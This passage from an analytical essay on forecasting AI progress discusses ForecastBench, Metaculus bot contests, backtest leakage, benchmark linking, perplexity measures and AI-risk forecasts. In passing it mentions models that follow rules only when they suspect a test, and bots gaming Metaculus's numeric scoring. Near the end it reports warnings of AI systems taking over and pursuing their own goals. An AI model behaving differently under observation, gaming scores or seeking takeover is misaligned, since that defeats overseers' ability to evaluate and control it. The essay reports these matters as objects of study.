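The published index can change even when the forecasts don't. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score were the same. It fell because the index includes the average market error, which had risen by 37% as harder questions resolved. The drift also made AI systems' improvement look smaller than it was. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the best AI system 75.8 in April, and Cassi had 76.6 in August. Undoing the index conversion shows that the best system went from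 about 0.002 worse than the market to 0.022 better.

The institute had listed the age of the human data as a caveat and planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. That round would remove the two-year gap, but without further rounds the human data would soon be out of date again.

### The price in the prompt

Dominus tested whether anyone on ForecastBench had beaten the market. After a correction for multiple testing, 442 of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better.

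This test uses the price on the due date, although Dominus describes it as using the price that entrants had been shown. The due-date price was harder to beat, with an average squared error of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for the older price in the prompt. An entrant that simply copied the older price would tend to count as losing, so the figure of 442 is probably too high. In a separate count that uses the older price, 204 of 273 entries on the public leaderboard, or 75%, scored no better than they would have by copying it.

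Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) do beat the due-date price if each is tested alone. Dominus thinks it fair to test them alone because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, the only elite human group in the test, but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute had singled out because it was leading the leaderboard.

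It is hard to tell how much the AI systems rely on the market price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. On market questions, the organisers' simple models score 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would score 70.9. But these models can't look up the news, so their scores are weak evidence about systems that can. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some referred to them in their reasoning.

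Other evidence also suggests that most models add little information beyond market prices. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the company Vaticinus, analysed 25 ForecastBench rounds and found that frontier models added almost no information, while superforecasters added about ten times as much. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a test called Prediction Arena, in which six models traded with real money. Most lost money, with losses of 16% to 31% on the exchange Kalshi.

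A market price is a much harder reference model to beat than the fixed map of small earthquakes that CSEP's models were tested against. An AI system that only matches the market price may still be very useful on questions that have no market. But if the system was given the price in its prompt, its score doesn't show how well it would forecast those questions.

### Bots against professionals

Metaculus avoids this difficulty by hiding the human forecasts. Since 2024, it has held contests between AI systems, which it calls bots, and its Pros, people chosen for their record on the site. In the first contest, Metaculus required bots to submit through a programming interface and banned people from entering each forecast by hand.

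In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. A new question opened every two hours and closed after an hour and a half. Ten Pros answered 99 of the same questions, with three days for each, and the bots' turn came in the last hour and a half of that time. Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on the other questions, so a bot that had been lucky on the shared ones gained no advantage in selection. It then took the median forecast of each team for yes-or-no questions. If an event happens, the bots' score is

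100 ln(*p*_bots / *p*_Pros),

so zero means a tie and a negative number means the Pros did better. A score of −20 means the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
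| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

The last result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The bots showed no clear progress over the first four seasons, then almost closed the gap within a year. The summer interval is still wide enough that either side could actually be six points ahead.

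Pros did better against the bots in the individual rankings, taking nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. Combining bots helps only if they forecast well. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Bots have also done well against a wider field. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in that summer's Metaculus Cup, which was still under way on 20 August. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build such bots.

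Metaculus also runs 65 bots of its own, which it leaves unchanged for the whole season. They share a prompt but use different models or research tools. In eight pairs that differed only in how much reasoning the model did, the version that reasoned more won every time. CSEP's most useful comparisons were similarly between versions of ETAS that differed in one setting. The eight results are not fully independent, however, because all the pairs answered the same questions.

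Bot makers could exploit the automatic scoring of some numeric questions. These questions, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, could have only whole-number answers, but the scoring treated the answer as continuous. A bot could raise its score by putting sharp spikes of probability on the whole numbers, which people drawing a curve by hand could hardly do. Metaculus now converts such questions to a discrete format when it finds them.

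### How leaks spoil tests on past questions

A live test takes months, so developers often run pseudo-prospective tests, which they call backtests. Keeping the outcomes hidden from an AI system is hard, because the model may have seen the event in its training data, and a search may return an article from after the supposed forecast date. Telling the model to ignore the outcome doesn't work. Metaculus (2026) cites an experiment that found a 52% gap in Brier score between models told to ignore outcomes they had seen and models that had not seen them.

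Even a small leak of answers can lead to a false claim that a system matches human forecasters. A system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two past ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. A system as good as the superforecasters would also score about 0.108 if it learned the answers to 3% of the questions. AIA Forecaster's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results, but the share of questions affected could be higher because one question can involve many searches. Their live test had only 64 questions, too few to show whether the system was better or worse than the market.

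In another case, a model scored 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, better than the human crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). That score came after a statistical recalibration that nobody applied to the crowd's forecasts. Before recalibration, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. The model's advantage also did not hold on other questions.

Newer backtests are stricter. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) poses every question as of 1 July 2026, after the main training of all eight models it tests, and limits their searches to material published before that date. Such a test gives immediate feedback on open-ended research, but it can still favour newer models, as the forecasting company FutureSearch acknowledges of its own backtest. A model trained closer to the forecast date knows the recent news better and can search more effectively, even if it knows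 none of the outcomes.

### Scientific advances and economic trials

Two studies of scientific results used training cutoffs in this way and reached very different conclusions. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, turned 4,760 published advances into questions. When asked which of four approaches would achieve an advance, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time. But the six models tested were right only 45% to 53% of the time about whether an advance would happen at all, which is worse than the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no". All six also tended to predict dates that were too late, by 9.5 months on average for GPT-5.4.

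Part of this failure is another case of the forecaster's dilemma, because the questions were drawn from results that had already appeared. Every date question concerned an advance published by March 2026. A forecaster who correctly thought an advance equally likely to come at any time in the next five years might name a date two and a half years away, which would be too late for every advance that came soon enough to enter the test. The yes-or-no questions have a similar flaw. One asked whether a very specific finding about opioid drugs in mice would appear by December 2025. GPT-5.4 sensibly said no because such a narrow result was unlikely, but 43% of the test's answers were "yes" because of how the questions were chosen.

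Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, began with researchers' registered trial plans, so the questions included treatments that turned out to do little. The models had no search tools and forecast results first released after their cutoffs. On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a mean squared error of 0.021, in units based on each outcome's standard deviation, compared with 0.040 for predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

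Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier and asked the models to report any results they recalled. Twenty-one papers is a small sample, and the study had no human comparison. It still gives better evidence of foresight than the test on published advances, because the questions didn't depend on what the researchers later found.

### Forecasters that could be handed over as code

ForecastBench and FutureEval show that organisers can produce hundreds of questions a month, accept outside entries and score them all by the same rule. They also show the value of open records, which let Dominus, an outsider, rescore 423,396 forecasts within weeks of the parity claim. CSEP's daily Californian forecasts, by contrast, took seven years to become public.

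Neither test fully prevents developers from intervening in their systems. Metaculus lets bot makers change their bots during a season, so a good score partly reflects the judgement behind those changes. Developers could in principle submit an AI forecaster to a testing centre as code, as seismologists do with earthquake models. The centre would need the model, the prompt, the search tools and the program that combines the answers.

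Forecasts from an open-source program can become impossible to reproduce. Anyone can copy nostreambot, the best open-source entry in spring 2026, which came 11th, but it sends its questions to commercial models over the internet. If a company withdraws one of those models, nobody can reproduce the old forecasts. CSEP lost STEP in a similar way, through a software licence. A centre could avoid this by using models whose files it can store, along with a dated archive of news. It should also save every answer, since the same model can respond differently to the same prompt.

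### From general questions to AI progress

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI forecasters at least as good as the best people on ordinary questions, but calls AI progress an anomaly where the usual techniques seem to fail. In the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in 2026, and AI solved one in September. The wider record of forecasts about AI progress is more mixed, and Alexander notes that some experts see no special difficulty in forecasting it.

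There are good reasons to doubt that the skill carries over. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots includes the line "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". This is sound advice on a site where about 70% of questions resolve "no", but it would have made forecasts worse before the jumps on MATH and FrontierMath. ForecastBench's market questions are also mostly about subjects where less changes. Half of them have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so traders consider them nearly settled.

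Decisions about AI often depend on conditional forecasts, such as how likely an accident is if a company adopts a certain safeguard. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute is now using a computer strategy game to study forecasts of cause and effect, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

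Scoring AI questions separately, over enough independent developments to tell skill from luck, would directly test whether the skill carries over. The current contests are too broad for that. In spring 2026, the 297 scored questions covered 17 subjects, and Metaculus had Pro forecasts for only 99 of the questions. Some questions that mentioned AI companies were about business or politics, such as whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

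## Deciding what happened: resolution criteria and the record of AI progress

CSEP can settle whether an earthquake counts by looking it up in an official catalogue. Seismic networks keep these catalogues for their own purposes and list every earthquake they detect, whether or not anyone forecast it. AI has no such catalogue. Companies choose which models and tests to publish scores for, and many of the tests are obsolete within a few years. Anyone who writes a question about AI progress must therefore also write resolution criteria, which specify who will decide the outcome and on what evidence.

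### What the public record contains

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from trends in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a system (*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, 2026). The public data could not support the analysis, so Costa audited the data instead. The audit covers 62 systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 35 are open-weight (anyone can download the trained model) and 27 are closed.

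Only seven of the 62 systems have both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. All the open-weight systems have compute estimates, but none has a time horizon. Among the closed systems, 26 have time horizons but only eight have compute estimates, none of them from 2026. A curve relating compute to time horizons would therefore rest on seven points, all from before 2026. The gaps also depend on which companies disclose their compute and when, so they are not random.

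The record also depends heavily on METR, which supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative observations (73%). Sixteen sources contributed, but by a standard index the record is as concentrated as if it came from 1.85 sources of equal size. Costa appears to have counted the 50% and 80% horizons of the 26 systems separately, although METR reads both from the same fitted curve. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45 (58%), so an error in METR's tasks could still affect most of the record.

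Costa worked alone and selected the systems partly to suit the original forecasting project, so these percentages describe only the sample. METR's share would probably be much smaller in a collection of every published benchmark score. The shortage of systems with both measurements is harder to dismiss, because a larger sample still wouldn't include the compute figures that companies keep secret. METR could reduce the shortage by testing more open-weight models.

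### Linking an old test to a new one

For 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon test with version 1.1. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the new version added longer tasks, dropped flawed ones and made AI progress look much faster. A revision like this can change a system's score even though the system is the same. Testing some systems on both versions shows how the two scales relate. Costa fitted a line to seven such systems:

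log₂(new horizon) = *a* + *b* log₂(old horizon).

If *b* is 1, the revision multiplies every horizon by the same factor and leaves growth rates unchanged. Costa found a slope *b* of 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. With that slope, a doubling on the old version corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and a doubling time of seven months would shrink to 5.8 months without any change in the AI systems. Some of the apparent acceleration may therefore come from the new tasks, although they may also measure long horizons better than the old ones.

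Seven systems are too few to establish the slope precisely. A link of this kind has an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 1 only if the departure is at least about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% departure would take 31 systems with similar noise and spread. The calculation also treats the old horizons as exact, which tends to make the slope look smaller than it is.

The choice of scale can matter as much as the number of systems. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope relating their scores on the two tests was 1.31 in percentage points but 0.98 in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. The scales differ because a rise from 90% to 95% adds five points but more than doubles the odds of a right answer. MMLU-Pro also differs in content, so neither slope proves that the two tests measure the same ability.

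It would be safer to choose the anchor systems before a revision is needed, spread them across the range of ability and run them on every new version of the test. Open-weight models suit this well because a testing centre can store them. But even good anchors can't link two tests at levels of ability that no anchor has reached.

### Tests that wear out

MMLU also shows how a benchmark can stop being useful for forecasting. Understanding AI reports that scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a system could hardly score much above 93% without having seen the answer key. A forecaster asked whether AI would reach 97% would have had to predict whether a system would cheat. AI companies have also stopped reporting MMLU scores.

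Contamination, in which a test's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, can raise scores in the same way. There is evidence of contamination for many widely used tests, and leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked. Keeping the tasks secret limits contamination, but then outsiders can't check the scoring.

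A forecasting question that names a benchmark and its version may still be ambiguous. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems explore unfamiliar environments. The model scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. A question about whether a model would reach 90% could resolve either way unless its writers specified the software.

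Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. If a model follows its developers' rules only when it suspects a test, even a correct forecast of its test result would be poor evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that does not use tasks at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over *N* tokens is

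*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*,

and the perplexity is e^*L*. This is the log score from weather and earthquake forecasting with its sign reversed, so a lower loss is better. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on a collection of OpenAI's internal source code. If that is a natural logarithm, the model was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

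Perplexity is appealing as a long-term record because nobody has to grade answers or keep inventing harder tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that it has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, and cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models.

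Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve but noted that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives figures for four models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

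Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models released almost three years apart. A forecaster who predicted no progress over that period would have scored well on perplexity but missed the jump in FrontierMath scores.

The heights of the published curves can't be compared either, because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Part of the problem is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.00 per token with tokens averaging four characters, and another has a loss of 1.20 with tokens averaging five. The second looks worse, but its loss per character is 0.24, compared with 0.25 for the first. Measuring every model's loss per character on the same unpublished text would solve this,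 if the companies let someone else hold the text.

Kaplan also warned that a company could evade a limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as capable. And a limit on loss alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Both are strong objections to a limit, but they matter less for a forecasting question, as long as nobody is penalised for a low loss. The bigger problem is that forecasters can't tell from a loss figure what a model can do. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A testing centre could ask forecasters to predict this for the next model.

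### Asking a judge, asking a panel or counting events

Some questions are too broad for any single benchmark to settle. For example, the XPT asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI usually means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

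A named judge makes the question easy to settle, but forecasters then have to predict how one person will use a disputed word. The judge may die, refuse to answer or adopt a different definition. The choice of judge can also decide the outcome. AGI Society reports that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, said in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", without giving a definition or test. If the XPT had named Huang instead of Bostrom, the question might already have resolved "yes".

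LEAP's question requires more than half of its panellists to agree that AGI exists, so one unusual opinion can't decide it. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is much clearer than the term "AGI" alone, but no panellist could check every occupation. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article describes the standard differently, as exceeding the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

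The question covers the period up to 2100, and the median expert's date for AGI, if it comes by then, is 2050. LEAP has committed to only three years of surveys from 2025, so nobody knows who will be on its panel in 2050, or whether the panel will still exist. A panel question with such a distant deadline needs rules for replacing members and for what happens if the panel closes.

Another option is to count events, as seismologists do, by forecasting how many problems on a fixed list AI will have solved by a given date. A count conveys more than a single yes or no, and an error about one problem changes it by only one. But one new model may solve ten problems in a week, so the ten successes are far from independent. Someone also has to check all the problems for solutions with equal care. Seismologists can estimate the magnitude above which their network detects almost every earthquake, but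 a count of AI achievements may rise simply because more people are looking.

Benchmarks suit narrow questions with short deadlines, and counts work where someone maintains a complete list of the events. Judges and panels are best kept for claims that neither method can capture, and they should have a written definition to apply and a named replacement.

### Two dates for AGI

In 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means human-level thinking across a broad range of mental abilities, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). One test he has proposed is whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did a few years later.

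Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg has given a 50% chance of "Minimal AGI" by 2028. Legg uses the term for an AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. Very few people could derive general relativity, so a system could meet Legg's standard long before it met Hassabis's.

Legg's date falls at the early end of Hassabis's range, but the two forecasts use different standards, so Legg doesn't necessarily expect faster progress. If a system matched typical people in 2027 and another passed the Einstein test in 2029, both forecasts would look accurate. Legg also gave a probability, while Hassabis gave a range of dates without saying how likely it was. To compare them, an organiser would need to ask each forecaster how likely each standard is to be met by the same dates.

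Definitions can change survey results by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also report that different wording can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition is the same.

### The question LEAP did not ask

LEAP's first report originally presented a forecast of its panellists' judgements as a forecast of AI progress. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI would outcompete any human software engineer and compress years of research into days or weeks. The survey had instead described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened.

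A forecast of the share of panellists who will call progress rapid is different from a probability that progress will be rapid. Suppose Ann gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects all the panellists to call it rapid if it happens and none to if it doesn't. LEAP scored this question by squared error, so her best answer is the average share she expects, 23%. Ben is certain that progress won't be rapid but expects 23% of the panellists to call it rapid anyway, so he also answers 23%. Their answers don't show that they disagree about how likely rapid progress is.

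The wording "best matched" causes a further problem, because a vote for "slow" would not mean that the slow scenario had come true. Even that scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so panellists who expected less progress than that had no scenario that fitted.

Readers pointed out the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report. In the new wording, the average expert thinks 23% of the panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The institute defended the question itself, arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, but a vote can be counted and used to score the forecasts.

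That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but correcting the report could not fix the answers panellists had already given. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. Others probably did too, so nobody knows how many panellists meant 23% as a share of votes and how many meant it as a probability.

A better survey would first ask panellists for their own probability of each scenario, then for the share of votes they expect if progress is rapid and if it isn't. The organisers could score the vote forecasts for whichever condition occurred. They might never score the first answer, but it is the one readers most want to know.

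### A week of software work

Suppose someone predicts that "AI will do a week of software work by 2028". By one reading, this has already happened. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to METR's November update, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The report also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. METR's usual standard is success half the time, but an employer might expect more.

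If METR's curve has the same shape as GPT-5's, with β about 0.8, a system needs a 50% horizon of 40 × 4^(1/0.8), or 226 hours, to succeed on 80% of 40-hour tasks, compared with 40 hours to succeed on half of them. The last column of the table shows how much later systems would meet each standard if the trend continued.

| Success rate on 40-hour tasks | 50% horizon needed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | none |
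| 80% | 226 hours | 9 months |
| 95% | about 1,590 hours | 19 months |

"By 2028" is also ambiguous, since it could mean by the beginning or the end of that year. A version that can be scored might read:

> Will METR estimate an 80% time horizon of at least 40 hours for any AI system released to the public before 1 January 2028? The estimate must use the tasks and method from METR's 20 November 2026 update. The answer will be based on figures published by 31 March 2028.

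The question is limited to public systems because outsiders can rarely check claims about internal ones. The extra three months give METR time to test systems released in December.

This is narrower than the original prediction. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse when success depended on judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A system could pass the 40-hour mark and still be a poor replacement for a programmer whose job includes deciding what to build.

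A change in method alone could decide the outcome. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would move a system from 30 hours to between 38 and 44. The organisers should therefore accept corrections of mistakes until 31 March 2028 but ignore changes of method. After that date the result should be final, to avoid a repeat of what happened with M8, whose score was reopened when the magnitude of the Iturup earthquake was revised.

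If METR introduces new tasks, the organisers should ask it to keep running the old ones, because converting the threshold would be a poor substitute. Suppose the old and new versions agree at one hour and their scores are related by the slope that Costa found between versions 1.0 and 1.1. Forty hours on the old version would then become about 86 on the new one, but the 95% interval for the slope gives a range of 43 to 169. The organisers should convert the threshold only if they have anchor systems above and below 40 hours, and they should publish the formula before anyone knows the new scores.

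An estimate of exactly 40 hours counts as "yes", and the organisers use METR's unrounded figure. Near misses are hard to judge because the estimates are so uncertain. The interval that Cotra reported for Claude Opus 4.6 implies a standard error of nearly one doubling. With errors of that size, a system whose true horizon is 20 hours has about a 14% chance of an estimate above 40 hours. If METR tested ten such systems and the errors were independent, there would be a 78% chance of at least one estimate above 40 hours.

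Requiring the whole interval to lie above 40 hours would prevent most "yes" resolutions that were due to chance, but it would also delay a "yes" whenever METR had too few long tasks for a precise estimate. The organisers could ask both versions of the question. A large gap between the forecasts would show that forecasters expected METR's estimate to remain imprecise.

The rule for cancelled tests needs the most care, since testers may cancel a test because AI has become too good for it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a system will reach the threshold. Suppose also that the chance of METR abandoning the test before measuring the result is 50% if a system reaches the threshold and 10% if none does. The probability of a measured "yes" is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the probability of a measured "no" is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the organisers void the question whenever METR abandons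 the test, the forecaster's best answer is 0.30/0.66, or 45%, even though they think the chance of a system reaching the threshold is 60%.

The organisers can reduce this bias by counting a published statement from METR that a system's horizon is above 40 hours as a "yes", even if METR can't give an exact figure. If METR stops testing for another reason, such as lack of money, a substitute named in advance should run the stored tasks. The organisers should void the question only if that is impossible, and then for every forecaster. They should also ask forecasters at the start how likely the test is to remain in use, so that readers can distinguish forecasters' doubts about AI from their doubts about the measurement.

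## Forecasts of AI risks that may never resolve

METR can settle a question about 40-hour tasks by publishing a figure, but if humanity went extinct, no one would be left to score the forecasts. This also removes the incentive to forecast honestly. Let *q* be the chance of extinction and *p* the forecast. Forecasters receive a Brier score only if humanity survives, so their expected score (negated so that higher is better) is −(1 − *q*)*p*². This is highest at *p* = 0 whatever *q* is, so a normally proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for calling extinction impossible.

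Organisers could score forecasts of a catastrophe that left survivors, but such a catastrophe may happen once or never. That is too few events to distinguish a 1% forecast from a 2% one, which takes about 40.

Unlike earthquake forecasts, forecasts about AI can also change whether the predicted event happens. A warning may lead companies or governments to prevent a disaster. A forecast can also help make itself come true. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI progress. They compare this to Moore's Law, an observation about computer chips that manufacturers turned into a shared schedule.

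Suppose a government will restrict AI if the published forecast of catastrophe exceeds 10%, and that restrictions would cut the true chance from 20% to 2%. A forecast above 10% would lower the chance to 2%, and a forecast of 10% or less would leave it at 20%, so no published forecast can be right. Forecasters could still be accurate if they gave separate forecasts for the risk with restrictions and the risk without them.

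### What the XPT's participants expected

The XPT asked for the chance of human extinction and of catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The table shows median forecasts for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the figures for all causes. The institute published the AI figures in later posts, including *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

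| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most, in percentage points, about AI, perhaps partly because they expected powerful AI at different times. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI, or AI with a comparable effect on the economy, would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI, to above 1.5%. That is more than half the experts' figure.

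The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had correlations close to zero with all their estimates of long-term risk, so accuracy is little guide to whose estimates to trust. Short-term skill may still matter for long-term forecasts, because the 38 questions contained few independent surprises. Each person's accuracy score was therefore partly luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks slightly favours their view, but those benchmarks measure how fast AI improves, not the risk that it will kill people. The next large group of XPT questions resolves in 2030.

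Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when feedback that could embarrass them is far off. But someone who expects little harm until AI can automate its own development would make the same pattern of forecasts without any bias.

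The estimates may be unreliable. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters. But even a tenth of that effect, 0.6 orders of magnitude, would change an estimate by a factor of four. For comparison, the two groups' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI differ by a factor of eight.

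The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out before the end.

### The warnings of 2026

In 2026, two prominent AI researchers gave warnings with much earlier dates. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he began by saying there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one person against the US military.

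A week later, Paul Christiano put the risk over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" in an interview published as Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports his conditional estimate for three years. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that AI had a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*.

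| Warning | Deadline | Obstacle to scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: "high risk" of takeover | November 2029 | No probability |
| Christiano: takeover, nearer 10% than 1% | November 2027 | No exact probability |
| Christiano: superintelligence, about one in three if companies don't slow down | November 2027 | No test for "superintelligence" or "slow down" |
| Christiano: takeover, near 50% if companies don't act | November 2029 | No list of sufficient actions |
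| Hubinger: AI kills everyone, more than 10% | September 2036 | A lower limit only, and no survivors if it happens |

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, turned Christiano's comparison into a single number. Although that is a natural reading, his words could also describe an estimate of 4%, which is above the midpoint between 1% and 10% on a logarithmic scale (about 3%). Maxwell's (2026) report of Hubinger's warning, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, included the condition "without proper safeguards", but TMTPost's report did not. A scorer would have to ask Hubinger whether the condition was part of the forecast.

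Christiano's forecast of superintelligence is the easiest to turn into a scorable question. He described systems much better than people at almost everything, which organisers could represent with a list of tasks. They would also have to define what counts as companies slowing down, and void the question if that happened.

A forecast of a 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year is hard to test, because a year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against it, though opponents may treat it as a refutation. Such a year has a 90% chance if the risk is 10% and a 99% chance if the risk is 1%. Someone who initially gave the two estimates equal weight should therefore give the 1% estimate a weight of only about 52% after an uneventful year. Even an estimate of 0.01% would gain little more.

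Christiano advises companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. If they did and nothing happened, that would be even weaker evidence about the danger, because he could credit the pause and his critics could say the danger had never existed.

### Near-term questions that would change minds

One proposed remedy is to find cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change people's estimates of the long-term risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an attempt by 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were domain experts concerned about AI, and eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and proposing cruxes, most of which would resolve by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

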